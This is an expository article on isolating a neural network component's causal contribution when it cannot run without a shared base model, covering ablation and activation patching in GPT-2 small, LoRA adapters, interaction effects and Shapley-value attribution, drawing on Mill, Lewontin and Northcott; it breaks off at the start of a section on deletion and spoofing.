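# Isolating a Component's Contribution When It Cannot Be Removed Independently of a Shared Base Model

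## Components, base models and the three ways they are tied together

Interpretability research studies how neural networks arrive at their outputs. Researchers often try to measure how much of a network's behaviour depends on one component, which may be a single neuron, a layer, or a set of changes that later training made to the network. Developers want these measurements so they can monitor a model for dangerous behaviour, edit it, or predict how it will act on unfamiliar inputs.

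A component's contribution is hard to measure when the component cannot work alone. Most components of a language model depend on a pretrained network, the base model, for their inputs, and many also share its weights. A researcher can usually remove the component and run what is left, but cannot run the component without the base model, so only half of the obvious comparison is possible.

### Weights, activations and the residual stream

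A neural network contains two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input. The network computes the activations afresh from each input. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes the weights as implementing an algorithm that transforms the activations step by step into an output. In this terminology, a neuron is one entry in a vector of activations.

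Most language models are transformers. A transformer cuts a text into tokens (words or fragments of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers to predict the next token. Later interpretability work has largely adopted the description that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues gave in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). Each token position has a residual stream, a running sum of vectors. Every layer reads the stream, computes something from it and adds the result back:

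xₗ₊₁ = xₗ + f(xₗ, l)

Here xₗ is the stream entering layer l, and f is the layer's computation. After the last layer, a matrix converts the stream into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. A token with a higher logit is more likely to come next.

Layers come in two types. An attention layer contains several attention heads, which move information between token positions. Each head computes an attention pattern, the proportions in which it takes information from the current position and those before it. A head "attends to" a token when the proportion for that token's position is large. The head then uses separate weights to transform the information and adds the result to the stream at the current position. A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layer processes each position separately, passing the vector there through a wide row of neurons and adding the result to the stream at the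 same position.

Although the stream is a sum, a component's contribution can't be read directly from its own term. Each term f(x) depends on x, the stream the component receives, which already contains what earlier components added. If an early head's output changes, the outputs of later heads change too, even though their weights stay the same.

### Pretraining, fine-tuning and adapters

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, they adjust the weights so that the model predicts the next token in a body of text of up to tens of trillions of tokens (Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques, *TuCo*, 2025). The result is the base model. Fine-tuning trains the base model further for a narrower purpose, such as following instructions. The resulting fine-tuned model has the same architecture but different weights. When fine-tuning can change every weight, the change contains as many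 numbers as the base model.

An adapter is a cheaper alternative. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, froze the base model and trained only a small addition to some of its weight matrices. To a frozen matrix W₀ with d rows and k columns they add a product BA, where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and r is far smaller than d or k. The output of the adapted matrix is then

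h = W₀x + BAx

Training starts with B at zero, so the adapted model begins as an exact copy of the base. For the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, using r = 4 and adapters on two kinds of attention matrix reduced the file to store from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

An adapter stored in its own small file can be removed from the base model, since subtracting BA from the combined weights restores the base. But the adapter cannot run without the base, because BA and the base weights multiply the same input x, which comes from the base's embedding and earlier layers.

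### The indirect object identification task

Many experiments on isolating components test GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, on a small task called indirect object identification (IOI). *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) gives the example prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model completes with "John". The subject, Mary, appears twice in the prompt, and the indirect object, John, appears once.

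In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) generated such sentences from 15 templates and measured the logit difference, which is the score of the right name minus the score of the wrong one. Across 100,000 examples, the difference averaged 3.56. A gap of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The right name scored higher in 99.3% of the examples.

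One simple way to solve the task is to find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other. Wang and colleagues traced a version of this procedure to 26 attention heads in seven classes. In the table, 9.6 means head 6 of layer 9, counting both from zero.

| Class | Heads | Role in the Mary and John sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first "Mary" to the token after it |
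| Duplicate token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Attend from the second "Mary" to the first and record its position |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Signal the same repetition, using what the previous token heads copied |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Carry that signal to the end of the sentence and turn the name movers' attention away from "Mary" |
| Name mover heads | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to "John" and raise its score |
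| Negative name mover heads | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Matter little normally; as a group, make up for the name movers when these are disabled |

When the researchers simulated full attention to a name, each of the three name movers placed that name among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Four of the eight backup heads behave much like name movers, and the other four attend to or copy the subject to varying degrees.

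The account has gaps. The 26 heads reproduce 87% of the full model's logit difference when the output of every other head is replaced with an average. Wang and colleagues did not analyse the MLP layers, yet GPT-2 small fails at the task when every MLP layer after the first is disabled.

### Ablation, activation patching and the appeal of removal

Ablation replaces a component's output with a value that carries no information about the input. To ablate name mover head 9.9, a researcher runs the same sentence template many times with unrelated names, averages what the head adds at the final word, and inserts that average while the model processes the original sentence. The average may still indicate that a name comes next, but no longer which name. The researcher measures the head's effect as the resulting fall in the logit difference.

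Activation patching replaces the component's output with its value from another run. The researcher might first run the sentence with its second half changed to "John gave the apple to", for which the right answer is "Mary", and save what head 9.9 adds at the final word. Inserting that vector into the original run tests whether the head's output carries the identity of the name, and how far it shifts the prediction towards "Mary". Li and Janson point out that some researchers use the term "activation patching" for ablation itself.

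Behind both procedures stands a counterfactual idea of cause. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, take it from the philosopher David Lewis, who held that one event depends causally on another if it would have happened with the other and would not have happened without it. Interpretability researchers make this a quantity, the indirect effect:

IE = m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂))

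In this formula, m is the measured output (such as the logit difference), x is the input and z is the component. The component would take the value z₁ without intervention, but the researcher sets it to z₂, which "do" marks as an intervention.

Removing a component and measuring what changes shows what the component adds when the base model is present, because the base model is in both terms of the subtraction. Subtraction alone does not show how much of a joint effect belongs to the component. Removal does show whether a head has any part in producing a behaviour, which a correlation between the head's activity and the behaviour leaves open. It also requires no theory of how the model solves the task, so a researcher can simply try all 144 heads of GPT-2 small in turn.

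### Three kinds of dependence

A component can be tied to its base model because it acts on the base's activations, because it shares weights with other functions, or because training fitted it to that particular base. These ties often occur together, but they cause different problems.

The name mover heads are a clear example of dependence on supplied activations. Their own weights copy whichever name they attend to, and the S-inhibition heads largely determine which name that is, through one signal about the identity of the repeated name and another about its position. Without changing any weights, Wang and colleagues replaced the S-inhibition heads' outputs with outputs from sentences in which the two names had swapped roles. The logit difference went from 3.55 to −3.16, so the wrong name now led by almost as much as the right one had. Reversing only the position signal gave −0.99, and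 reversing only the identity signal gave 1.77. Other late heads also responded, so the name movers don't account for the whole change, but their attention patterns showed that they had switched names. A name mover such as head 9.9 therefore raises the score of the right name only while earlier layers supply the usual signals.

A head can also use the same weights for several functions, though a label like "name mover", which comes from one task, suggests only one. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) derives a head's functions from its weight matrices. It finds that the three name movers copy names and the two negative ones suppress them, but that each of the five also implements many other relations. Ablating head 9.9 disables all of its relations at once, while the IOI score measures only the loss of name copying. The weights alone don't show how much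 the other relations matter in ordinary text.

The induction heads are another example. Earlier work described them as continuing repeated sequences. After "A B" and a later "A", they raise the score of "B". In the IOI task, their output instead points to the first "Mary". Sharkey and colleagues consider such cases typical. They note that neurons and heads both respond to several unrelated kinds of feature, a property called polysemanticity, and conclude that networks do not naturally divide into neurons, heads or layers.

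Dependence through training shows up when researchers move a fine-tuning change to a different base. In *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release*, Rinaldi, Capitani and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a pretrained CLIP model, which relates images to text, on image-recognition tasks. They then added the resulting change in weights, unaltered, to a second CLIP model with the same architecture but different pretraining data. The first model had reached well above 95% accuracy at reading house numbers after fine-tuning. Adding the change to the second model cut its accuracy on that task by 22 points from an initial 45.97%, and its accuracy on satellite images by 7.62 points from 49.02%.

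Part of the mismatch arises because the order of units is arbitrary. Shuffling the neurons in a layer, together with the matching weights in the next, leaves the network's function unchanged, so neurons at the same position in two separately trained models need not have the same role. When Rinaldi and colleagues reordered the change to fit the second model, accuracy on house numbers rose 3.64 points above that model's starting level, far less than the gain in the original model.

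For adapters, the term BAx shows why. Dinh, Liu and colleagues explain in *GRAFT* (2026) that an adapter's output is a function of the activations it receives, and that "those activations belong to the backbone rather than to the adapter" (the backbone is the base model). If the same matrices are attached to a different base model, they receive inputs unlike any they were trained on. *Cross-LoRA* (2025) states that an adapter trained on one model does not work on another unless it is retrained or converted first.

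An adapter can still help when it is attached to a close relative of its original base. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ReLoRA*, trained an adapter on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model for MMLU, a test of knowledge across many subjects. They then continued the base model's pretraining on biomedical papers, product reviews, computer science papers and news in turn, and attached the old adapter after each stage. The result was always worse than with the original base but better than with no adapter. The best of the four results came after the last stage, when the base had undergone the most extra training, so the amount of further training does not by itself predict how much performance is lost. Adapters depend on a particular base to varying degrees, and an adapter is strictly useless only when it has no base or one too different to work with.

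A single adapter can be tied to its base model in all three ways. It takes the base model's activations as input, and training has fitted it to those activations. Once a developer merges it, the single matrix W₀ + BA supports both the base model's original functions and the new one.

### What replaces the component, and what is held fixed

Every removal requires choosing what replaces the component's output. Zero is not necessarily neutral, because later layers can depend on the component's average output. Wang and colleagues found that zeros gave noisy results and used averages instead. The choice looks easier for an adapter, since leaving it out restores the base model. The base model underneath has no such default, so a researcher can only substitute another base, and the outcome then depends on which one, as the experiments with CLIP and Llama show.

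The researcher must also decide what stays fixed. Li and Janson require that an ablation change only the value of the chosen component and hold all other parts of the model fixed. In their procedure, the other parts keep their weights but recompute their outputs, so the outputs of later heads can change after the removal. A researcher could instead freeze those outputs at their original values.

Whether the other components are frozen or allowed to recompute can reverse a conclusion. When Wang and colleagues froze every other attention head and replaced one name mover's direct contribution to the logits, the logit difference dropped sharply for each of the three name movers. When they ablated all three together and let the later heads recompute, it fell by only 5% because the backup heads compensated. Someone who saw only the second result might conclude that the name movers hardly matter.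 The frozen run measures what these heads add directly to the output, and the recomputed run measures how well GPT-2 small performs without them.

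## Dividing an effect among causes that act only together

A small table of invented scores shows where subtraction causes problems. Suppose for now that a researcher can switch a base model and a component, such as an adapter, on and off independently, and that every combination can run.

| | Component absent | Component present |
|---|---|---|
| **Base model absent** | 0 | 0 |
| **Base model present** | 2 | 10 |

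Removing the component from the complete model lowers the score from 10 to 2, a contribution of 8. Removing the base model lowers it from 10 to 0, a contribution of 10. Both measurements are correct, but the contributions add up to 18 when the complete model scores only 10. Eight of the points need both the component and the base model, so removing either one eliminates them, and the sum includes them twice.

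Those 8 points are the interaction, the amount by which the joint effect differs from the sum of the separate effects. With Y for the score, a first subscript for the base and a second for the component:

I = Y₁₁ − Y₁₀ − Y₀₁ + Y₀₀ = 10 − 2 − 0 + 0 = 8

The interaction is also the amount by which each factor's effect changes when the other is added. The component adds nothing without the base and 8 points with it, a difference of 8. The base adds 2 points without the component and 10 with it, which is also a difference of 8.

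### Mill on causes that add up

In *A System of Logic* (1843), John Stuart Mill described experimental methods for tracing effects to causes. For simplicity, the methods assume that each effect has one cause and does not mix with the effects of other causes. Mill knew that effects often do mix, and in the chapter *Of the Composition of Causes* he described a favourable case in which causes "compose", meaning that their joint effect equals the sum of their separate effects. For example, if one force pushes a body north while another pushes it east, the body ends up where it would have if the forces had acted one after the other.

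When causes compose, dividing the effect is easy. Each cause has the same effect alone as it has alongside the others, so that effect is its share of the joint effect, and the shares sum to the whole.

The invented scores violate the second premise because the base alone scores 2 and the component alone scores 0, but together they score 10. Mill's example of such a failure was chemistry, where two substances combine into a third whose properties are not the sum of theirs. He still considered composition "by far the more ordinary case".

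A transformer contains both cases. Heads in the same layer add their vectors to the residual stream, so their outputs combine there as forces do. Their effects on the logits may not add up in the same way, because later layers transform the stream nonlinearly.

### Lewontin on causes that interact

In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, first published in 1974, the geneticist Richard Lewontin (2006) argued that some effects cannot be divided among their causes. He criticized the practice of calculating how much of a human trait comes from genes and how much from environment. He accepted that a doctor can ask whether a patient's condition comes from a single rare gene or from the ordinary mixture of many genes and circumstances, since these are alternatives. But every person's traits result from both genes and environment, so those two are not alternative causes.

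The argument assumes that genes produce a trait only by acting in some environment, and that causes of a single event can be assigned separate quantities only if they operate independently. When two bricklayers build a wall, each works independently, so counting each one's bricks measures their contributions fairly. But if one person mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it would be absurd to compare the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks. It follows that a person's height does not divide into so many inches from genes and so many from environment.

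By the same reasoning, the score of 10 does not divide into points from the base and points from the component. Lewontin supported the second premise with examples but did not prove it, so someone could still propose a rule of division and defend it.

Biologists had a way around the problem, the analysis of variance. Instead of dividing one individual's height, they divided the differences in height across a population:

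Y − m = (G − m) + (E − m) + GE + e

Y is the individual's height and m the population average. G is the average for everyone with the same genes, E the average for everyone in the same environment, GE the interaction and e the remaining error. The same equation fits the invented scores. If the four combinations are equally common, the average score is 3 overall, 6 with the base present and 5 with the component present. The complete model scores 7 above the overall average, which splits into 3 for the base, 2 for the component and 2 for their interaction.

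Lewontin objected that such figures describe a particular population and reveal little about how the causes work. The variance that seems to come from either genes or the environment depends on the distribution of the other. The next table applies the method to the invented scores to show how large this dependence can be. The component is present in half of the runs, independently of the base, and only the frequency of the base changes.

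| Runs with the base present | Variance from base | Variance from component | Variance from interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 52.9% | 23.5% | 23.5% |
| 90% | 18.4% | 73.5% | 8.2% |
| 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The four scores are the same in every row. Experiments on a single base model correspond to the last row, where the component accounts for all of the variance even though it scores nothing by itself.

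A factor can also have large effects that average out. Lu and Bourrat (2022), in *On the causal interpretation of heritability from a structural causal modeling perspective*, give an example with two plant genotypes in three environments. From the first environment to the third, one genotype goes from 5 units to 15, while the other falls from 27 to 13. Environment strongly affects both genotypes, yet it is assigned only 0.7 of a total variance of 49.7, because the average of the two genotypes is nearly the same in all three environments.

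Lewontin recommended studying the norm of reaction, which lists the outcome for every combination of genes and environment. The two-by-two table of scores is a norm of reaction for a base model and a component. Lewontin accepted that the analysis of variance describes how the causes work only when changing genes has the same effect in every environment. In that case, Mill's composition holds and there is no difficulty in dividing the effect.

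### Forces, genes and Northcott's contrasts

The philosopher Elliott Sober asked in 1988 why this problem seems not to arise in physics. Northcott (2006), in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, adapts Sober's example of a particle subject to gravity and electricity. Suppose gravity alone would accelerate the particle by 3 units, electricity alone by 2 in the same direction, and both together by 5. Switching off gravity removes 3 whether or not electricity is on, so gravity's share is 3 by any method of counting.

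No such experiment is possible for a person's height. Nobody can develop without both genes and an environment, so neither factor has a separate effect that could count as its share of the height. Sober concluded that "there is no such thing as *the* way science apportions causal responsibility", and that scientists in each field understand the problem differently.

Northcott disagreed and offered one definition for every science. The strength of a cause C is

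E(C₁ & W) − E(C₀ & W)

where E is the size of the effect, C₁ the actual level of the cause, C₀ an alternative level and W the background conditions. Northcott ignores a complication, which is that changing C can also change W. The definition gives 3 for gravity when C₀ is no gravity. For genes and environment it also gives definite numbers, but they depend on the alternative. Northcott's invented data are the heights in centimetres of corn plants with three breeds and three fertilisers.

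| Breed | SuperGro | FastGro | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Expensive** | 145 | 115 | 85 |
| **Normal** | 140 | 110 | 80 |
| **Cheap** | 135 | 105 | 75 |

The plant in the top left corner is 145 cm tall. Its genes have a strength of 145 cm compared with having no genes at all, and its environment also has a strength of 145 cm compared with one in which nothing grows, such as interstellar space. If the alternatives are instead the other breeds and fertilisers on sale, the Expensive breed has a strength of 145 − (140 + 135)/2 = 7.5 cm, and SuperGro has a strength of 145 − (115 + 85)/2 = 45 cm. Northcott attributes the belief that genes and environment cannot be compared to people implicitly choosing total absence as the alternative, which makes the two factors look identical.

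The effects in the corn table are additive. Changing Green to SuperGro adds 60 cm to every breed, and changing Cheap to Expensive adds 10 cm with every fertiliser, but neither factor produces any height without the other. Additive results across the tested versions of a component and a base are therefore no evidence that the component could do anything without a base.

Northcott (2008), in *Can ANOVA Measure Causal Strength?*, concludes that a cause has no unique strength, even after the effect has been specified. A farmer choosing between better seed and better fertiliser, for example, needs to know which seeds and fertilisers are available. In a similar invented example, changing the fertiliser is worth 7.5 units and changing the breed is worth 2.5 under one set of options. Under another set, they are worth 3 and 5, so the better purchase switches from fertiliser to breed.

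A cause's measured strength depends as much on how everything else is set as on the alternative it is compared with. In an example Northcott takes from Sober, Holmes shoots Moriarty, but Watson would have shot him if Holmes had not. If Watson does not fire in either term of the formula, Holmes's shot has a strength of 1, the full difference between Moriarty living and dying. If Watson fires whenever Holmes does not, its strength is 0. The same choice arises with the name mover heads of GPT-2 small, whose measured importance depends on whether a researcher lets the backup heads respond.

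Northcott assigns a strength of 145 cm to the plant's genes and another 145 cm to its environment. These add up to 290, twice the plant's height, but Northcott sees no paradox because their joint strength is still 145. The contributions of 8 and 10 in the model example are legitimate in the same way. Each measures the effect of one change, so they need not sum to the total. Northcott therefore shows that interacting causes of a single event can be assigned quantities, contrary to Lewontin's wording, but does not show how to divide the event among them.

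### Causes and background conditions

People usually say that striking a match caused a fire, and seldom mention the oxygen. In Northcott's formula, oxygen is part of W, since a struck match lights only if the air contains enough of it. Researchers treat the base model the same way when they hold it fixed and vary an adapter. The base is then a background factor that must be in place for the adapter to have its effect.

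Fire needs both oxygen and sparks, and the one that varies is treated as the cause while the other is the background. The formula doesn't assign these roles. If a factory keeps a chamber free of oxygen while machines strike sparks inside, and a fire starts because air leaked in, the oxygen is the cause and the sparks are the background.

In 2007, the philosopher Kenneth Waters distinguished potential from actual difference makers, a distinction Lu and Bourrat use to defend some conclusions about heritability. A potential difference maker is a factor whose change would change the outcome. An actual difference maker also varies in the population under study, and its variation produces variation in the outcome. In an ordinary room, oxygen is a potential difference maker for fire, and striking a match is an actual one.

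Waters's distinction is objective once someone has specified the population, because whether oxygen levels differed between the cases doesn't depend on anyone's interests. But the choice of population is still open, and it can change which cause is the actual difference maker. If a researcher runs one base model with and without an adapter, the adapter is the actual difference maker. Xu and colleagues instead attached one adapter to successive versions of a Llama model, so the base was the actual difference maker among the results with the adapter attached.

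A claim such as "the adapter produces this behaviour" is therefore true or false relative to a comparison. It does not imply that the base contributes little, because holding a factor fixed keeps it from differing between the cases compared but does not change its role in the mechanism.

### The Shapley value as a rule of division

Game theory has a formal reply to Lewontin. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley asked how the members of a group should divide what they earn together when each subgroup would earn a different amount. Treat the factors as members of the group and the score as earnings. Write v(S) for the score when only the factors in the set S are present. The Shapley value of factor i among n factors is

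φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that does not include i, |S| is the number of factors in S, and the exclamation mark denotes a factorial. The second bracket is the difference that factor i makes when it joins S. The first is the proportion of all possible orders of arrival in which exactly the factors in S arrive before i. The Shapley value is thus the average difference a factor makes, over every order in which the factors could arrive.

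With two factors there are two orders. If the base arrives first, it adds 2 and the component then adds 8. If the component arrives first, it adds 0 and the base then adds 10. The averages are

- component: (8 + 0)/2 = 4
- base: (2 + 10)/2 = 6

and they sum to the complete model's score of 10. Shapley proved that this formula is the only one that satisfies four conditions, or axioms:

- **Efficiency:** the shares add up to the score with all factors present minus the score with none.
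- **Symmetry:** two factors that make the same difference to every combination of the others receive equal shares.
- **Null player:** a factor that never changes the score receives nothing.
- **Additivity:** if a score is the sum of two other scores, each factor's share is the sum of its shares in those two.

The figures 4 and 6 follow from the axioms. The score is the sum of 2 points that appear whenever the base is present and 8 points that appear only when both factors are. The component is a null player for the 2 points, so the base receives them. The factors are interchangeable for the 8 points, so by symmetry and efficiency each receives 4. By additivity, the base receives 2 + 4 = 6 and the component 0 + 4 = 4.

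The Shapley value is therefore a rule for dividing the effects of interacting causes, and the only one that meets a set of reasonable conditions. Whether it refutes Lewontin is less clear. If a wall needs both a mortar mixer and a bricklayer, the Shapley value credits each with half of it, however long each one worked. The split is equal by symmetry, since there is no wall if either person leaves. It does not measure which of them did more of the work.

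*Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) considers a smoker who worked with asbestos and developed lung cancer. In the data it uses, the risk of lung cancer is 0.12% with neither exposure, 0.95% with smoking alone, 0.67% with asbestos alone and 4.51% with both. If neither exposure ever prevents cancer, the chance that this worker would have avoided it without smoking is (4.51 − 0.67)/4.51, or 85%, and the chance without asbestos is 79%. As shares of responsibility, these would add up to 164%.

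Luo and colleagues instead consider each kind of person the worker might be. Some people get cancer only if they smoke, some only if they work with asbestos, some from either exposure, some only from both together, and some regardless of exposure. An exposure receives full responsibility if only it matters and half if both do. Averaging over the possible kinds of person gives smoking 51.77%, asbestos 45.57%, and the worker's underlying vulnerability 2.66%. Dividing the Shapley values of the four risks by 4.51 gives the same percentages.

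This method assumes an equal split, and that assumption affects most of the result, because the same risks imply that at least two thirds of cancers in workers with both exposures would not have occurred if either exposure had been absent. Counting smoking first, and then whatever asbestos adds, would give smoking 18% and asbestos 79%. Advertisers use an extreme version of such a rule when they credit a sale entirely to the last advertisement the customer clicked. Subtracting a base model's score from a fine-tuned model's score also counts the base first, which gives the base 2 points and the component 8.

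### Two MLP layers in GPT-2 small

Researchers can test all four combinations of two factors when both are components of one network and the rest stays in place. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) does this for pairs of MLP layers in GPT-2 small on the Greater-Than task. A typical prompt is "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", and a sensible completion is a number above 32. The score is the average logit of the year endings above 32 minus the average logit of those up to 32.

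To ablate a layer, Vaidvanathan and colleagues replaced its output at each position with its average over prompts whose first year ends in 01. Over 1,000 prompt pairs, ablating MLP1 alone lowered the score by 0.374 and ablating MLP2 alone lowered it by 0.517. (Layers are numbered from zero.) Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the two separate effects.

The single ablations overstated the total in the example of the base and the component, but here they understate it because MLP1 and MLP2 partly do the same work. Removing MLP1 has an effect of 0.374 when MLP2 is in place and 1.107 − 0.517 = 0.590 when MLP2 is already gone.

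The Shapley values give each layer half of the extra 0.216:

- MLP1: (0.374 + 0.590)/2 = 0.482
- MLP2: (0.517 + 0.733)/2 = 0.625

The value 0.733 is the effect of ablating MLP2 when MLP1 is already ablated. The shares sum to 1.107 and rank the layers in the same order as the single ablations.

Other pairs in the same network behave more like a component and its base. When MLP0 and MLP2 are both ablated, the loss is 0.391 smaller than the sum of the losses from ablating each alone. MLP2 uses input from MLP0, so it contributes less once MLP0 is gone. Earlier work on the task had described the early MLP layers mostly as a chain in which each relies on those before it. The measurements fit that description for MLP0 with each of the next three layers and for MLP1 with MLP3, but not for MLP2 with either MLP1 or MLP3.

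The figures 0.482 and 0.625 were calculated with the rest of GPT-2 small held fixed. Including MLP0 as a third factor could change both, because the average would then cover runs in which MLP0 is missing. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that the effect of ablating a set of components is the sum of the single effects plus an interaction for every subset of two or more. Three components have four such subsets, and ten have 1,013. Exact Shapley values for all 144 heads of GPT-2 small would require evaluating 2¹⁴⁴ combinations, so researchers have to sample combinations or group the heads.

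### An average that describes no actual case

The component's Shapley value is 4, even though adding the component never changes the score by 4. It raises the score by 8 when added to the base and by 0 when added to nothing.

Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, examine the same feature in a toy network with inputs a and b and output

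d = a + b − ab

Each input reaches the output by a direct path and by a path through a hidden unit c, where the two inputs meet and form the product. To test the paths separately, Liu and colleagues give each one its own copy of its input and compare the original copies with copies set to zero. With a = b = 1 the output is 1, and the paths have these effects:

| Path | Removed from the full network | Added to an empty network | Average over all contexts |
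|---|---|---|---|
| a → d | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a → c → d | −1 | 0 | −½ |
| b → c → d | −1 | 0 | −½ |
| b → d | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Sum** | **0** | **2** | **1** |

The path from a through c lowers the output by 1 if the matching path from b is active, and otherwise has no effect. Removing each path on its own from the full network counts the product twice, so the effects total 0. Adding each path on its own to an empty network never counts the product, so the effects total 2. Only the averages of these effects, which are the Shapley values, add up to the true output of 1. However, this path's Shapley value of −½ does not correctly predict the result of deleting it in any context, because its actual effect is always −1 or 0.

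Liu and colleagues' own measure, Complete Path Contribution, gives the same number by a different calculation. It sums the small effects of each path as the inputs increase gradually from zero to their actual values. When the inputs have covered a fraction α of the distance, the product term is −(αa)(αb). A small step dα in a's copy alone changes that term by −αab dα. Adding these changes from α = 0 to α = 1 gives −ab/2, which is −½ when both inputs are 1. The measure equals the Shapley value whenever the output is linear in each path's copy of the input separately, as it is here. In other networks the two can differ, although the contributions still sum to the total change in output.

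Averages are not always this misleading. In a network trained to recognise handwritten digits, Liu and colleagues measured the effects of the 100 strongest paths through one neuron in 3,001 contexts, resetting different sets of other neurons to their baseline values. The contributions stayed close to the measured effects, with a gap much smaller than many of the differences between contexts. An average describes actual cases less well when the effect varies more, and a component that does nothing without its base is close to the worst case.

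### When the component cannot run alone

In the toy network, a researcher can produce every context in the average. But an adapter cannot run without a base model, so the "component alone" cell in the table of scores has no measured value. The 0 in that cell was invented, and several of the results depend on it.

The component's effect given the base is 10 − 2 = 8, which can be measured because both runs are possible. The base's effect given the component, the interaction and the Shapley values all depend on the missing score, that of the component without the base. If that score is s and the score with neither factor is still 0, the base's effect given the component is 10 − s, the interaction is 8 − s, and the Shapley values are 4 + s/2 for the component and 6 − s/2 for the base.

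| Assumed score for the component alone (s) | Component's effect given the base | Base's effect given the component | Interaction | Shapley values (component, base) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 8 | 14 | 12 | 2, 8 |
| 0 | 8 | 10 | 8 | 4, 6 |
| 4 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 6, 4 |
| 8 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 8, 2 |

Depending on the assumption, the component gets credit for one fifth or four fifths of the score, and the interaction can be larger than the complete model's score of 10 or zero. Measurements on the original base model cannot show which row is right.

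A researcher can stipulate a substitute, most simply by declaring that a missing model scores 0, much as Northcott assigns zero height to a plant in interstellar space. Northcott is cautious about such cases, remarking that whatever it means for a plant to be "without genes" or "without environment", it presumably implies no growth. Setting every weight of the base model to zero would reveal nothing about a particular adapter, although it looks more like an experiment. The adapter would receive a vector of zeros and return zeros, so every adapter would score the same, good or bad.

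Another substitute is a different base model, which produces a real score but measures something different. When Rinaldi and colleagues moved the house-number change to a second CLIP model, it lowered that model's accuracy by 22 points. Using that model as the "absent" base would make the interaction 22 points larger than the effect of the change on its original base. With the reordered change, which raised accuracy by 3.64 points, the interaction would be 3.64 points smaller than the original effect. The size of the interaction depends on the choice of second model and on how carefully someone fits the change to it.

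One can also drop the average and use only the order that can occur. The base model must come first, because the adapter cannot run without it. Counting in that order gives the base 2 and the component 8, which sum to 10 without any value for s. This convention is reasonable and matches how developers build the models. However, it assigns the whole interaction to the component, so the 8 includes everything the base model does only when the adapter is attached.

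## Removing a component and choosing what takes its place

Removing an adapter restores the base model, but an attention head has no such default. Later layers take a vector of fixed length as input, so a researcher who disables a head still has to supply values to replace its output.

Replacing a head's output with zeros adds nothing to the residual stream, but it is not neutral, because training fitted the later layers to the head's usual output. For this reason, Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024) warn in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* that ablating a component is not the same as removing it. In their account, ablation systematically shifts the activations, and an ablation score describes the effect of that shift.

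Even removing an adapter avoids the problem only if the researcher removes all of it. Most adapters change matrices in many layers, so deleting the term BA from one layer gives the adapted matrices in later layers inputs they did not receive in training.

### Types of ablation

Let M(x) be the model's normal output on input x, and A(x) the component's normal output. M(x, a) is the model's output when a researcher replaces A(x) with the value a and recomputes everything after the component. The common types of ablation differ only in the choice of a.

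| Ablation | Ablated model | What replaces the component's output |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | M(x, 0) | Zeros |
| Mean | M(x, E[A(X′)]) | Its average over the inputs of the task |
| Resample | M(x, A(X′)) | Its output on another input, drawn at random |
| Counterfactual | M(x, A(π(x))) | Its output on an edited version of the same input |
| Optimal | M(x, a*) | The constant that damages the predictions least |

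Here X′ is a random input from the task, drawn independently of x, E is the average, and π is a rule for editing the input. In the IOI task, π replaces the names with random other names and keeps the rest of the sentence. Counterfactual ablation is activation patching from an edited prompt. Averaging over many of these prompts gives counterfactual mean ablation, which Wang and colleagues used on the heads of GPT-2 small.

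*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, splits a head's output into two parts:

A(x) = μ + δ(x)

The mean μ is the same for every input, and δ(x) is the deviation from it on input x. Zero ablation removes both, mean ablation removes only δ(x), and resample ablation keeps μ but replaces δ(x) with another input's deviation.

The two parts of a head's output, its mean μ and its variation around μ, can differ sharply in how much they contribute. Suppose a head adds the same vector on every input of a task, and later layers fail without that vector. Mean and resample ablation then change nothing, so the head appears to contribute nothing, while zero ablation causes a large loss. Mean ablation in effect treats μ as a background factor and measures only the contribution of the variation.

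Li and Janson call an ablation total if the replacement is statistically independent of the input. Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation are all total. Counterfactual ablation is only partial, because an edited sentence still shares most of its words with the original. Adding random noise to a component is also partial, because the result still depends on the original value.

Information can also leak into a replacement by accident. IOI prompts vary in length, and the last position of the longest prompt occurs only in that prompt, so the "average" output at that position is just that prompt's own output. Li and Janson pooled the late positions to prevent this.

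### Deletion and spoofing

To compare the methods, Li and Janson use the ablation loss gap:

Δ = E[L(ablated model's output, M(X))]

The loss L is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they are identical. It is computed against the intact model's predictions, not the correct answers, so a component that introduces errors also counts as important, because removing it changes the predictions.

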